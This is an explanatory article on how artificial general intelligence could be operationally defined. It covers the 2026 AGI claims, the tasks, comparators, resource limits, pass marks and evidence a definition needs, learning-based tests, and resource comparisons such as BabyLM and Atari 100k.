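# Operational definitions of artificial general intelligence: learning with human resources versus passing benchmarks

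## What an operational definition of AGI has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means artificial intelligence with roughly the breadth of ability that a person has. Researchers and companies disagree about what that breadth requires, and many use the term without saying how to check whether a system qualifies. An operational definition gives a procedure whose outcome decides whether the term applies.

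Two claims in September 2026 that AGI had arrived were not based on any such procedure. On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). When a reporter asked him whether OpenAI had reached AGI (ynet, *OpenAI חשפה את GPT-6 וטוענת*), he said "I think we're there" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*), but left readers to decide whether Astra qualified for them. Three days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, congratulated OpenAI on X and wrote "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). The AGI Society, which runs the main academic conference on the subject, reviewed both statements a few days afterwards in *Evaluating Recent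 Claims of AGI* (2026). It pointed out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted.

Both men had also played down the term. Not long before the Astra post, Huang had called it effectively meaningless, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'*. He had also already announced AGI once that year, citing the popularity of AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks), according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Brockman told the same briefing that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", remarks that Siegler (2026) quotes from the trade press in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called it at best "a very poorly defined term", according to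 Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*. Critics had nothing they could measure to show that Huang or Brockman was wrong.

### Where the term came from and who now depends on it

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in a paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant machines that could acquire general knowledge, reason with it, and take the place of human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. Few people noticed the phrase until around 2002, when Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI lab DeepMind, suggested it to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel as a title for a book of papers, and it caught on.

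The term "artificial general intelligence" caught on as a complaint about narrow AI research. In 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it could only play chess. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute recalls in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that some researchers thought their field had become too focused on single tasks like this and wanted a name for the older goal of general intelligence. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, took the name as an insult to everyone else's research.

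"General" was at first contrasted with "narrow", and a machine can be general without being good. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* describes a pocket calculator as superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models as general but barely articulate. Many people now use "AGI" for a machine that is superhuman as well. The range of tasks has also shrunk. Mitchell says that common definitions dropped the physical world once it was obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects, so AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later of whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. A speaker who uses the term without defining it could therefore mean any level of skill and any of these ranges of tasks.

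The definition of AGI matters because forecasts, contracts, company filings and government policies have all used the term. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI might be five to ten years off and now expects it in 2028 or 2029. Nobody can check either forecast without knowing what would count as AGI. An earlier agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft made AGI a contractual trigger, and Brockman had to explain to reporters that it no longer was one. Caporal's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* counts 29 companies that have used "AGI", "superintelligence" or a close variant about their own business in filings with the US securities regulator since January 2023, 21 of which began after June 2025. Fourteen describe it as an opportunity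 and six as a risk. Governments also refer to AGI in strategies and policies, but Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that no regulation could fit all the definitions in use.

### How companies build and run a language model

Most of the systems in this dispute are language models, and several of the arguments depend on how these models acquire their abilities. A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its input is text that software has split into short pieces called tokens, and its output is a probability for each token that could come next. Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine those probabilities. To write an answer, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the function again.

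Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Engineers run the model over an enormous body of text and, batch by batch, adjust its weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. A model that predicts the next word of a tax guide well must have learned something about tax. For this reason, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues in Musser's article that mastering language makes a much broader capacity possible.

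Later training turns the text predictor into an assistant. Engineers train it on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a person or a program grades the attempts, and engineers adjust the weights to favour those with better grades. The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* includes a statement in which OpenAI attributes Astra to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model do what its makers and users intend).

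The company then usually freezes the weights and releases the model. Conversations with users do not change the weights, although the company may train a later version on those conversations. Hassabis counts this among the unsolved problems, since people apply new experience to future situations and current models do not automatically do so. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning.

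A frozen model can still get better at a task temporarily, through in-context learning. If someone puts a firm's accounting manual in the input, the model's answers will draw on it for as long as the manual stays there. According to ynet, Astra's input can hold about 1.05 million tokens, which is enough for several thick books.

A harness is the software around a model that feeds it inputs, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. It determines what the model receives as input and what comes back after the model acts, and it can change scores substantially. On one test of unfamiliar games, Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on whether the harness let it keep its reasoning between moves, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

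That test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. A persistent weakness of benchmarks is contamination: the training text may contain the questions or close copies of them, so a high score may reflect recall.

### The five parts of a definition

Suppose a software company says its system can learn to keep a firm's accounts as well as a person can. Anyone who wants to check this must first specify five things, and a definition of AGI must specify the same five.

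An operational definition of AGI has to specify, among other things, which tasks a system must be able to do. Keeping accounts, for example, may mean entering invoices and matching them against the bank statement. It may also include doing the payroll and the tax return, phoning a supplier about a missing receipt, and suspecting that two invoices for the same sum are one invoice sent twice. A system could do the data entry flawlessly but be unable to handle the phone call.

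A definition also has to settle the comparator, the person or group the system is measured against. For an accounting task, this could be an adult with no accounting experience, a trainee at the end of a course, or an accountant with twenty years' practice. The same system can pass or fail depending on which comparator is chosen.

The resource condition limits the data, time, instruction, computing power or money that the system may use. A new bookkeeper might get two weeks of handover, last year's books and a colleague to ask. The system might get the same, or its makers might give it the ledgers of ten thousand firms with the right answers marked and have engineers write special software for this client. The finished books could look identical in both cases, but only in the first has the system learned the job as a person would. Even then, the two are hard to compare, because the system's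 pretraining text probably included accounting textbooks and the bookkeeper had years of schooling.

The pass mark is the minimum performance that counts as success. If the firm makes 2,000 entries a month, a system that gets 95% of them right still gets 100 wrong. Someone also has to decide whether the mark applies to the average across tasks or to each task separately, since excellent invoices do not make up for an unfiled tax return.

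Finally, the definition has to settle what evidence the judges will accept. This could be a written exam, results from a simulated firm, a year of a real firm's accounts checked by an outside auditor, or the seller's word. The judges also need to know that all the evidence concerns one system. AGI Society raises this issue about OpenAI, which disclosed a proposed solution to a famous mathematics problem at about the time of the AGI claims. An unreleased model produced the proof and Astra only helped to verify it, so the proof cannot simply be credited to Astra.

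Published definitions usually settle only some of the five. MIRI's *What is AGI?*, a 2013 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents four early proposals. OpenAI's 2018 charter has a well-known one-line definition. Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI at work, gives a more recent one in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. His November 2026 post *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* applies it to a new model from Anthropic and concludes that the model is "almost" AGI.

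| Definition | Tasks | Comparator | Resource condition | Pass mark | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test, in the version of the $100,000 Loebner Prize | 30 minutes of free conversation, with sound and images | a human in conversation | none | half the judges take the program for a human | the judges' votes |
| Coffee test | making coffee in an average American house | none stated | none, but the robot must find its own way around | a cup of coffee | a demonstration |
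| Robot college student test | a university course | human students | classes taken in the same way as humans take them | a degree | the university's grades |
| Employment test | economically important jobs | the people who do them | none | the potential to automate the jobs completely | a vocational exam for each job, as MIRI suggests |
| OpenAI's charter | most economically valuable work | "humans" | none | better than the comparator | none stated |
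| One Useful Thing | most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer | most human experts | none | as good as the comparator | the writer's own trials |

The resource column is nearly empty. Only the robot student has to acquire its skills the way people do, and a machine could meet most of the other definitions after preparation of any length and cost. The AI researcher Yann LeCun raised this issue in November 2026, after Elon Musk had declared on X that superintelligence had arrived. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*, LeCun answered that no car yet drives itself in all conditions, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. His reply includes a task, a comparator and a resource condition, all of which were missing from Musk's post.

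Definitions of AGI come in three main kinds. A learning definition requires a system to learn new skills as well as a person does from comparable resources. A benchmark definition requires a stated score on a fixed set of tests. An open-ended capability definition requires a system to do something like "any cognitive task a human can do", without naming fixed tests.

### Four checks on a definition

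A definition can fill in all five parts and still be a bad one. Four checks catch most of the trouble.

Ordinary people should be able to pass a test for AGI. Humans are the one agreed example of general intelligence, so a test that nearly all of them would fail must be measuring something else, such as expertise or the combined knowledge of many specialists. The employment test has trouble meeting this requirement. MIRI doubts that any single human could pass the vocational exams for a long list of jobs, but defends the test by supposing that many unusually skilled people could if they had a lifetime to train for each one. Ordinary people are much more likely to pass the coffee test.

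A test for AGI should fail a system that has only memorised answers. Mitchell objects that a score on the bar exam or a similar test does not distinguish a system that repeats its training data from one that can learn flexibly. When a person passes, an examiner can reasonably assume a good deal about what else that person can do, but the same assumption is not justified for a machine. Engineering a system for one particular task can also make its score misleading, and MIRI gives two examples. In 1958 Allen Newell and his colleagues thought that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect, though they allowed that some trick might produce strong chess and explain nothing about thought. The other example is Google's early driverless car, which relied on precise maps of almost every road, made in advance.

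Outsiders should be able to run the test, because a developer testing its own system can choose the harness, the number of attempts and the results to publish. OpenAI produced most of the figures that accompanied Astra's release, whereas the independent ARC Prize Foundation organised the games test mentioned above. Outsiders also need access to the system, which rules out any claim about a model that its developer keeps to itself.

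An operational definition of AGI should lead two judges with the same evidence to the same verdict, but at present judges often disagree. In Musser's article, Agüera y Arcas dates AGI to the first models that had language, while Joscha Bach, one of the field's pioneers, denies that today's models qualify, because a truly intelligent system would not have to train on the whole internet first. More evidence about the models would not resolve this disagreement, because the two are applying different tests. Even a carefully drafted definition may leave room for dispute. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a scale of AGI levels that is far more explicit than most definitions, but Scientific American found that it still did not specify which tasks to use, how many of them make a system general, or how to establish the human baseline.

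The checks can conflict. Publishing every question lets any outsider run the test and any two judges compare their marking, but the questions will soon end up in training data. Keeping them secret makes memorising much harder, but then everyone else has to trust the organisers. A common compromise is to release practice tasks and keep the scored set secret.

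## Definitions that require learning as well as a person does

Under a learning definition, a system is an AGI if it can learn nearly any task a person can, to the same level and from the same data, instruction and practice. A model that has never seen a particular insurer's rules for handling claims could still qualify if it can learn them from the handbook and few weeks of supervised work that a new employee would get.

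### The condition in symbols

Let t stand for a task and r for the resources a learner has spent on it, such as hours of practice, worked examples and a teacher's time. H(t, r) is the performance that the human comparator reaches on task t after resources r, and A(t, r) is the system's performance after the same resources. Plotted against r, each of these is a learning curve. Finally, let b(t) be the human budget, meaning what a person would normally get when learning t. A system meets the definition if

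A(t, b(t)) ≥ H(t, b(t)) for nearly all t.

"Nearly all" is undefined until we specify how to sample tasks and what share of them a system may fail, for example 5%. Driving counts the same as thatching a roof if all tasks are weighted equally, but far more if they are weighted by the hours people spend on them. People also differ, so H has to be something like the median of a stated group. And r combines several kinds of resource, including the model's pretraining, which is the subject of a long dispute.

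A system that already performs a task at the human level before the test begins satisfies a learning definition without learning anything, so for familiar tasks the definition tests knowledge instead. Testers can avoid this by choosing tasks that the makers could not have prepared for, such as one firm's private procedures or a game invented after training ended. They could also count only the improvement over the starting level, but that would penalise systems that start with high scores, because a system that starts at 80% can gain at most 20 points, however fast it learns.

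The formula also assumes that the system starts fresh on each task. Copies of one model, each taught a single job, could therefore pass together even if no copy could retain the skills for two jobs at once. Ruling this out would require teaching one system several tasks in sequence and then retesting it on the early ones, which would make continual learning part of the definition.

### When the learning curves cross

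The verdict can depend entirely on the budget. In the following example all the numbers are invented. The task is processing insurance claims, and the score is the percentage of claims handled correctly after r hours of training:

H(r) = 95 × (1 − e^(−r/25))

A(r) = 40 + 35 × (1 − e^(−r/5))

The person starts at zero and rises slowly towards 95%. The system starts at 40% because it has general knowledge about insurance, learns the handbook within a few hours, and then levels off at 75%.

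| Hours of training | Person | System |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 40% |
| 10 | 31% | 70% |
| 39 | 75% | 75% |
| 100 | 93% | 75% |

The system would clearly pass this task if a judge set the budget at 10 hours and clearly fail if the judge set it at 100 hours. If most tasks were like this one, whether the system counted as an AGI would depend on the budget the judge chose.

Measuring speed doesn't solve the problem, because which learner is faster depends on the target score. The system reaches 70% in about 10 hours and the person needs about 33, but only the person reaches 90%, after about 74 hours. A judge could instead require the system to lead at every point up to 100 hours, but that rule would also fail a system that trailed for the first hour and led for the other 99.

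The least arbitrary budget is probably the one people get in practice. If insurers train new clerks for three weeks, b(t) is three weeks for claims processing, while for surgery it is many years. Using real training times makes the definition harder to manipulate, but it also makes the most demanding tasks the slowest to test.

### Teaching a machine as one teaches a child

The idea of giving a machine a human education is older than the term AGI. Turing (1950) wanted a machine that could pass for a person in conversation. He estimated that about sixty programmers might write such a program by hand in fifty years if none of their work was wasted, but he thought a faster method was desirable.

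Turing proposed instead to program a child's mind and educate it. He thought an adult mind resulted from its state at birth, its education, and its other experience. He hoped the state at birth contained so little mechanism that programmers could easily write it, and he assumed as a first approximation that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child. That assumption amounts to an early resource condition, although Turing offered it as an engineering estimate and not as part of a definition.

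Turing did not expect a machine's lessons to be identical to a person's. A machine without legs could not go out and fill the coal scuttle, but he took Helen Keller's education as proof that teaching can work whenever teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. He also argued that a pupil taught only by reward and punishment receives roughly as much information as the number of rewards and punishments given, so the machine needs a language as well. For the same reason, an hour of explanation and an hour of graded attempts should not be counted as equal amounts of instruction.

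Turing's estimate covered only the teaching. He expected to try one child machine after another and keep the better ones, a search he compared to evolution. The dispute over whether to count pretraining among the resources a machine uses to learn also applies to this search.

Nils Nilsson, another of AI's early leaders, proposed testing machines on paid work instead of conversation. His employment test, which Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis* quotes from his 2005 paper, measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do. His lecture slides give examples such as receptionist, housekeeping cleaner, financial examiner and computer programmer. The test sets no limit on resources, so a company could pass it with thousands of separately engineered programs.

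Nilsson argued against special-purpose systems and for "general-purpose, educable systems" that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. His research programme therefore required learning, although his test did not. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) adopts the passage in which he made this argument as its own goal.

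Adams and colleagues illustrate why this matters with Watson, the IBM question-answering system that beat two champions of the quiz show Jeopardy in 2011. To move its technology to insurance or call centres, engineers would have had to reprogram much of it and have people score relevant data. Adams and colleagues compare this to performing brain surgery on an employee before each new kind of task. Their first requirement for AGI is that new tasks should not need reprogramming.

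The paper also gives an estimate that could serve as a resource condition for the coffee test, in which a robot must make coffee in an unfamiliar house. It estimates that a 10-year-old who spent a week watching and practising in a variety of homes could then make coffee in the vast majority of homes. If the robot were given the same week, the test would specify all five parts of a definition for this one task. The comparator is the 10-year-old, the budget is the week, the pass mark is coffee to the householder's taste, and the evidence is a demonstration in the home of someone with no connection to the developers.

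Ben Goertzel's robot college student test is the clearest early test of learning, because the robot must take classes the way humans do. In a survey of the field, Goertzel calls graduation from school or university a relatively straightforward measure of human-level AGI, but says partial progress is much harder to measure. The test doesn't limit what the student knows at enrolment, a weakness that language models have since exposed. A model whose pretraining included the textbooks could pass many exams without learning anything in class.

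In one scenario in the paper by Adams and colleagues, people watch a program learn. The program joins a real high-school class through a virtual world on a large screen and receives the same textbooks as the other students. It starts with a few basic concepts, such as number, variable and function, and must use the techniques taught in a textbook to progress from its simple problems to its advanced ones. Judges assess how it approaches problems as well as whether it solves them. The scenario allows hidden staff to handle speech recognition and similar work, so a program that passed would not have done so entirely on its own.

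### Adaptation without a human comparator

Some researchers centre their definitions on learning and drop the comparison with people. Pei Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. His colleague Xu builds on this in *What is Meant by AGI?* (2024), defining an AGI as a computer that adapts to an open environment with limited computational resources and satisfies "certain principles".

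In an open environment, nobody has fixed the problems in advance, and past regularities may not hold in the future. To adapt, a system must tend to perform better while the environment stays relatively stable, and its internal state must change in some direction as it does. "Limited" means only that memory and processing speed are finite, whereas Wang's "insufficient" means that they fall short of what the situation demands. Xu uses the weaker word so that ordinary machine learning still counts as intelligent, and argues that limited resources are insufficient in an open environment anyway.

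Under Xu's definition, neither a calculator nor a program that solves hard problems by searching every possibility is intelligent, but a microbe may be if it can learn. A typical machine-learning system exhibits intelligence only while its engineers train it. A frozen language model is harder to classify because in-context learning improves its performance without changing its weights, and judges could reasonably disagree about whether its internal state has changed in Xu's sense.

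This is too permissive as an operational definition. It sets no standard of comparison and no passing score, so a system that improved very slowly would qualify. It limits computation but not data or teaching, so a system could use a million examples to learn what a person learns from five. Xu deliberately leaves the "principles" unspecified because researchers disagree about them. An evaluator would have to fill in most of the definition before using it.

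### A month of training, or several days on the job

An informal version requires an AGI to perform every task that people do at a computer as well as the median person after one month of training. This sets a sensible standard for chess. Most people don't know the rules, but the median person would be a modest player after a month's teaching, and the system only has to play that well. Read literally, however, the definition limits only the person's training, so the system's makers could spend years preparing it. It becomes a learning definition only if the system is also limited to the same month of training.

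A stricter version requires that a system need no more data than a person to learn anything. This limits the data but doesn't specify which tasks to test or what evidence would be enough. It would also exclude a system that learned every human job but needed twice as many examples as a person.

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, describes a practical test that he calls the Turing-AGI Test. A judge designs a work experience that lasts several days, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking real calls with regular feedback. The test subject, either a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and video-call software. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

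Neither subject knows the task in advance. Ng objects that the questions in ordinary benchmarks exist before the test, so developers end up tuning their models to them, at least indirectly. This is much harder when the judge can invent any job. It is also less likely that a system will already know the task, although any developer might have anticipated call-centre work, so an invented company with its own unusual rules would be a better choice.

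Ng gives the training period only as an example, so a judge could skip it, and the test would then measure what the machine could already do. He also doesn't say how many jobs a machine must pass, which matters because one job is poor evidence of generality. If judges drew 20 jobs at random and a machine passed them all, it might still fail about 14% of all jobs, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that it fails no more than 5%, it would have to pass 59 in a row. At three days each, the tests would take nearly six months, unless the judges ran several at once.

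### Speed of adaptation as a replacement for AGI

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Yann LeCun, want to keep the emphasis on learning and abandon the term AGI. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, they classify definitions by whether a system must do tasks straight away or learn them, and by scope. The scope may be anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or only the important things humans can do.

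In place of AGI, they propose superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI). A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They measure SAI by how quickly a system learns new skills. They think this is easier to assess than a definition based on performance, because testing everything a system can do would require an endless supply of benchmarks.

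The measure has gaps too. Speed can be compared only at a given level of skill. As the insurance example above shows, one learner can reach 70% sooner, but another may be the only one to reach 90%. Testers also still have to choose tasks. Five unfamiliar games would save them from testing thousands of skills only if speed on those games predicted speed elsewhere, which has to be checked. The definition itself has no time limit, so a system that needed a century of computing to master each job would satisfy it, even if it scored badly on speed. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that they leave "utility" for others to define, perhaps by economic value or social agreement.

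They also expect specialised systems to outperform general ones. In their view, the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry, because a system with finite resources does better at one task if it does not have to use capacity on others. This view is consistent with the formula, which starts fresh for each task and so allows copies of one learner to specialise, but it fits poorly with the popular picture of an AGI as a single system that can do everything.

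| Version | Tasks | Comparator | Resource condition | Pass mark | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's child machine | conversation, after an education | an adult | about as much teaching as a child gets | passing for a person | a judge's questions |
| Xu's AGI | whatever an open environment presents | none | limited memory and speed | a tendency to improve | none stated |
| One month of training | anything people do at a computer | the median person after the month | none for the system | as good as the comparator | none stated |
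| Human data efficiency | none listed | people | no more data than a person needs | as good as the comparator | none stated |
| Ng's test | a job of the judge's choice, done by computer | a skilled professional | several days, with training and feedback if the judge provides them | as good as the comparator | the work itself |
| Goldfeder and colleagues' SAI | anything humans can do, plus useful tasks they cannot | humans | none | better than the comparator, after adaptation | speed of learning |

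### Are people general because they can learn?

The main argument for learning definitions is that people's general intelligence must lie in what they could learn rather than in what they already know. Accountants and surgeons can't do each other's jobs, yet both count as generally intelligent. A machine that is general in the same way must therefore be able to learn too.

Two systems can have similar skills but differ in general intelligence. MIRI describes particular humans as terrible or mediocre at most tasks and far above average at only a few. It then imagines a "Kludge AI", a bundle of the best narrow programs available, with the same kind of profile. According to MIRI, the Kludge AI would still lack general intelligence because it could not necessarily solve arbitrary new problems or apply what it learned in one field to another.

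The claim that people can learn almost anything is less secure, and Goldfeder and colleagues deny it. They argue that even the limit of human adaptation is poor by an objective standard, since ordinary programs easily beat Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human chess player in history. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have finite memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

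The paper is probably right about real brains, but this barely weakens the learning definition, because the formula covers only tasks that people can learn, and H is whatever level they reach, however low. The paper also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no single algorithm works best for every problem. The definition avoids this difficulty too, because human tasks are a small and related subset of all problems. The remaining objection is that "general" is the wrong word for an ability of this size, and people who agree could keep the test and rename it.

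Differences between people are a bigger difficulty. A typical adult could learn any one of many jobs, but probably nobody could learn them all, and some jobs may be beyond most people however long they train. If the machine is compared with the median person and starts afresh on each task, the definition requires no more than a typical adult's ability to learn any one of many jobs. Comparing it with the best specialist in each field would require an ability that no individual human has.

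The step from people to machines is the weakest part of the argument. People have to learn their jobs, but a machine can be trained before an employer uses it. If its makers had trained it on every existing job, an employer filling one of them would have no reason to care how it got the skill. Its ability to learn would matter to the employer only when the work involved something outside its training, like a law passed last month or software that only one firm uses. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how much human work involves such things, and people disagree about that.

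Even if there is a lot of new work, that only shows that an AGI must be able to learn, not that it must learn from as few examples as a person does. A system that needed ten times as many examples could still learn a new tax form that millions of people fill in, but it could not learn a small firm's private procedure that has come up only six times. Requiring a system to learn from as few examples as a person does matters most for tasks like the second, where no more data exists, so a test of learning should include plenty of them.

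### The objection that learning has no single rate

In *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), Joseph Chen of the University of Tokyo argues that defining intelligence as learning efficiency is too simple because it presupposes a constant rate of learning. He imagines two students. Student A learns very quickly but slows down after mastering 90% of the material, while student B starts slowly but learns faster than A from that point on. Most subjects have no definite end, so he sees no way to say which student is more intelligent.

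This is a serious problem for ranking learners on a single scale, and it applies directly to SAI's measure of speed. The formula above avoids it by comparing two performances after a stated budget instead of using a rate, so the learning curves may take any shape before that point. The drawback is that "AGI" has to mean "AGI at these budgets". That seems acceptable if the judges fix the budgets before the test and publish the whole learning curves afterwards, so that a reader who prefers a different budget can look up the result.

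Chen also objects that "learning" means different things for people and machines. People learn continuously by interacting with their surroundings, much of the time without fixed answers. Most AI systems learn only during training, from prepared data. A tester would have to decide which sort of learning to measure, and the choice could favour people or machines.

The best reply is to measure only the results of learning. Ng's judge can give the person and the machine the same training and feedback through the same computer, and then compare their work. The test would still be biased towards the way people teach each other, because a course designed for people may depend on watching a colleague's hands, while a machine might do better with ten thousand written examples. But that bias is easy to justify in a definition that concerns human jobs, since this is how people actually teach them.

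In a chapter for the OECD, Ackerman takes the opposite approach, counting differences in learning among the obstacles to comparing people with machines. The chapter recommends comparing their knowledge and skill in particular fields, with tests that draw on professional licensing exams. Such exams are much easier to run than a training course, but recall helps on them, so they cannot show whether a machine would cope with a job that had no exam.

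Two of Chen's other objections have less force against a definition of AGI. He cites research that found children learn better than adults, which would imply that human intelligence declines with age. That is a problem for a theory of human intelligence, but a definition of AGI only has to specify whether it compares systems with children or adults. He also observes that machines can quickly memorise hundreds of thousands of items, so a measure of learning efficiency would rank people far below them. That is true for memorisation tasks, but the definition requires a system to keep up with people on nearly all tasks, and being far ahead on some does not make up for falling behind on others.

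## What counts as the same resources

Under a learning definition, a system and a person get the same resources, so someone has to decide when to start counting them. Suppose a 40-year-old accountant and a language model each spend a week learning a new payroll program. If the count starts on the first morning, both have had a week. If it starts at birth, the accountant has had 40 years of experience, and the model has had more text than a person could read in hundreds of lifetimes. Researchers have started comparisons between people and machines at birth, the first minute of a game, the first page of a textbook, or the first hour of a job.

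### From birth

The BabyLM challenge is a yearly competition in which researchers train language models on about as much language as a child hears. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller et al., 2025) estimates that a child hears 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. The organisers rounded this up to a limit of 100 million words for one track and set a limit of 10 million for another, which corresponds to the first two to five years of life.

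AI companies train language models on far more than 100 million words. Meta trained Llama 2, released in 2023, on 2 trillion tokens, which is 20,000 times that number. Tokens are usually a little shorter than words, so the ratio in words is nearer 15,000. A child who heard 7 million words a year would need more than 200,000 years to hear as much. Meta trained Llama 3.1, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, which raises the ratio in tokens to 150,000.

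The main grammar test in the BabyLM challenge is BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the higher probability to the grammatical sentence, so guessing scores 50%. For the human baseline, 20 paid evaluators judged 335 pairs each. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares the human scores with those of the best entries. The strongest entry is GPT-BERT, which won in 2024.

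| Learner | Language before the test | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT | 10 million words | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million words | 86% |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion tokens | 84% |
| Individual adults | a lifetime's | close to 90% |
| The same adults, answers pooled | a lifetime's | 96% |

GPT-BERT appears to match Llama 2 with a tiny fraction of the text, but the comparison favors GPT-BERT because part of its training consists of filling gaps using the words on both sides, and models of that type do better on BLiMP. GPT-2, which like Llama 2 only predicts the next word, scored 75% on BLiMP after training on 100 million words. The small models also do much worse on rarer constructions. After 10 million words, GPT-2 scored 65% on a test of the constructions that linguists cite when they argue that children must have inborn grammar. It barely beat chance at forming questions, and increasing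 the training text to as much as 100 million words didn't help. Children reach adult-like syntax by about five, after roughly 50 million words.

The failure that matters more for AGI is in learning from instructions and examples in the input. The organisers of the 2025 challenge hoped to test models this way, but Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, concluded that so little training data does not produce reliable in-context learning. They cite earlier research in which the internal mechanisms for it developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A child who has heard 50 million words can learn a new card game from a spoken explanation, but a model trained on the same amount of language can't yet do anything comparable. Language models currently acquire the ability to learn quickly from a manual by training on very large amounts of text.

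A word limit also leaves other resources unrestricted. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the 2026 rules, which let a model train on its 100 million words about ten times, for a billion words of exposure in all. Bazin and colleagues object that an infant hears each sentence once. The organisers reply that memories may let people learn from an experience again, though they consider hundreds of repetitions implausible. Entrants may also use a larger "teacher" model from an approved list. The teacher's output counts towards the word limit, but the text it was trained on does not.

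The entry described in *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026), which led the multilingual track when submitted, relied on outside help of this kind. A large language model summarised the official English text and translated it into Dutch and Chinese. With other changes, this took the entry 11 points above the baseline. Children also have teachers who know far more than they do and who simplify what they say, so it would be odd to forbid such help completely. But the count of 100 million words then leaves out some of the experience behind the result. On English grammar, the newest entries had not overtaken the older ones by 6 May 2026, while the competition was still open. The best English BLiMP score that *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports from the 2026 leaderboard on that date was 80.75%.

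### From first contact with a game

Researchers who test machines on video games usually start counting when the player first sees the game. In the Atari 100k benchmark, a program plays each of 26 games for 100,000 steps. Each step lasts four frames, which makes about two hours of play per game, as *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) explains. The program normally starts each game with random weights, so it has no earlier experience of games or of anything else. Researchers then convert its score to a human scale:

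human-normalised score = (program − random play) / (person − random play)

Random play scores 0% and the human reference scores 100%. The reference score comes from a professional player who, according to *DyMoDreamer* (2025), got to know each game under the same constraints as the programs.

EfficientZero, which Weirui Ye and colleagues published in 2021, was the first program to beat the human reference on average after two hours. It learned to predict what would happen in each game and used the predictions to plan ahead. Its mean score was 194% and its median was 109%. Later programs of a related type have often had a high mean and a low median. For example, DyMoDreamer has a mean of 156.6% and a median of 71.3%, and DIAMOND has a mean of 146% and a median of 37%.

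The mean is high because a few games allow scores far above the human reference. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists a human reference of only 12.1 points for Boxing and 0.1 for random play. A program that scores 60 points therefore has a normalized score of about 500%, and would still average about 100% if it scored zero on four other games. For a definition that requires human-level learning on nearly all tasks, the median is more informative than the mean, and the share of games above 100% would be better still.

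At this budget, programs still score far below the person in some games. In November 2026, *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* reported that its best program scored 1,204.5 points in Alien, against 7,128 for the person, and 291.9 in Amidar, against 1,720. These are about 15% and 16% on the human scale. Researchers who only want high scores still allow much more practice. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) gives its programs 200 million frames per game, or about 926 hours at the usual 60 frames a second.

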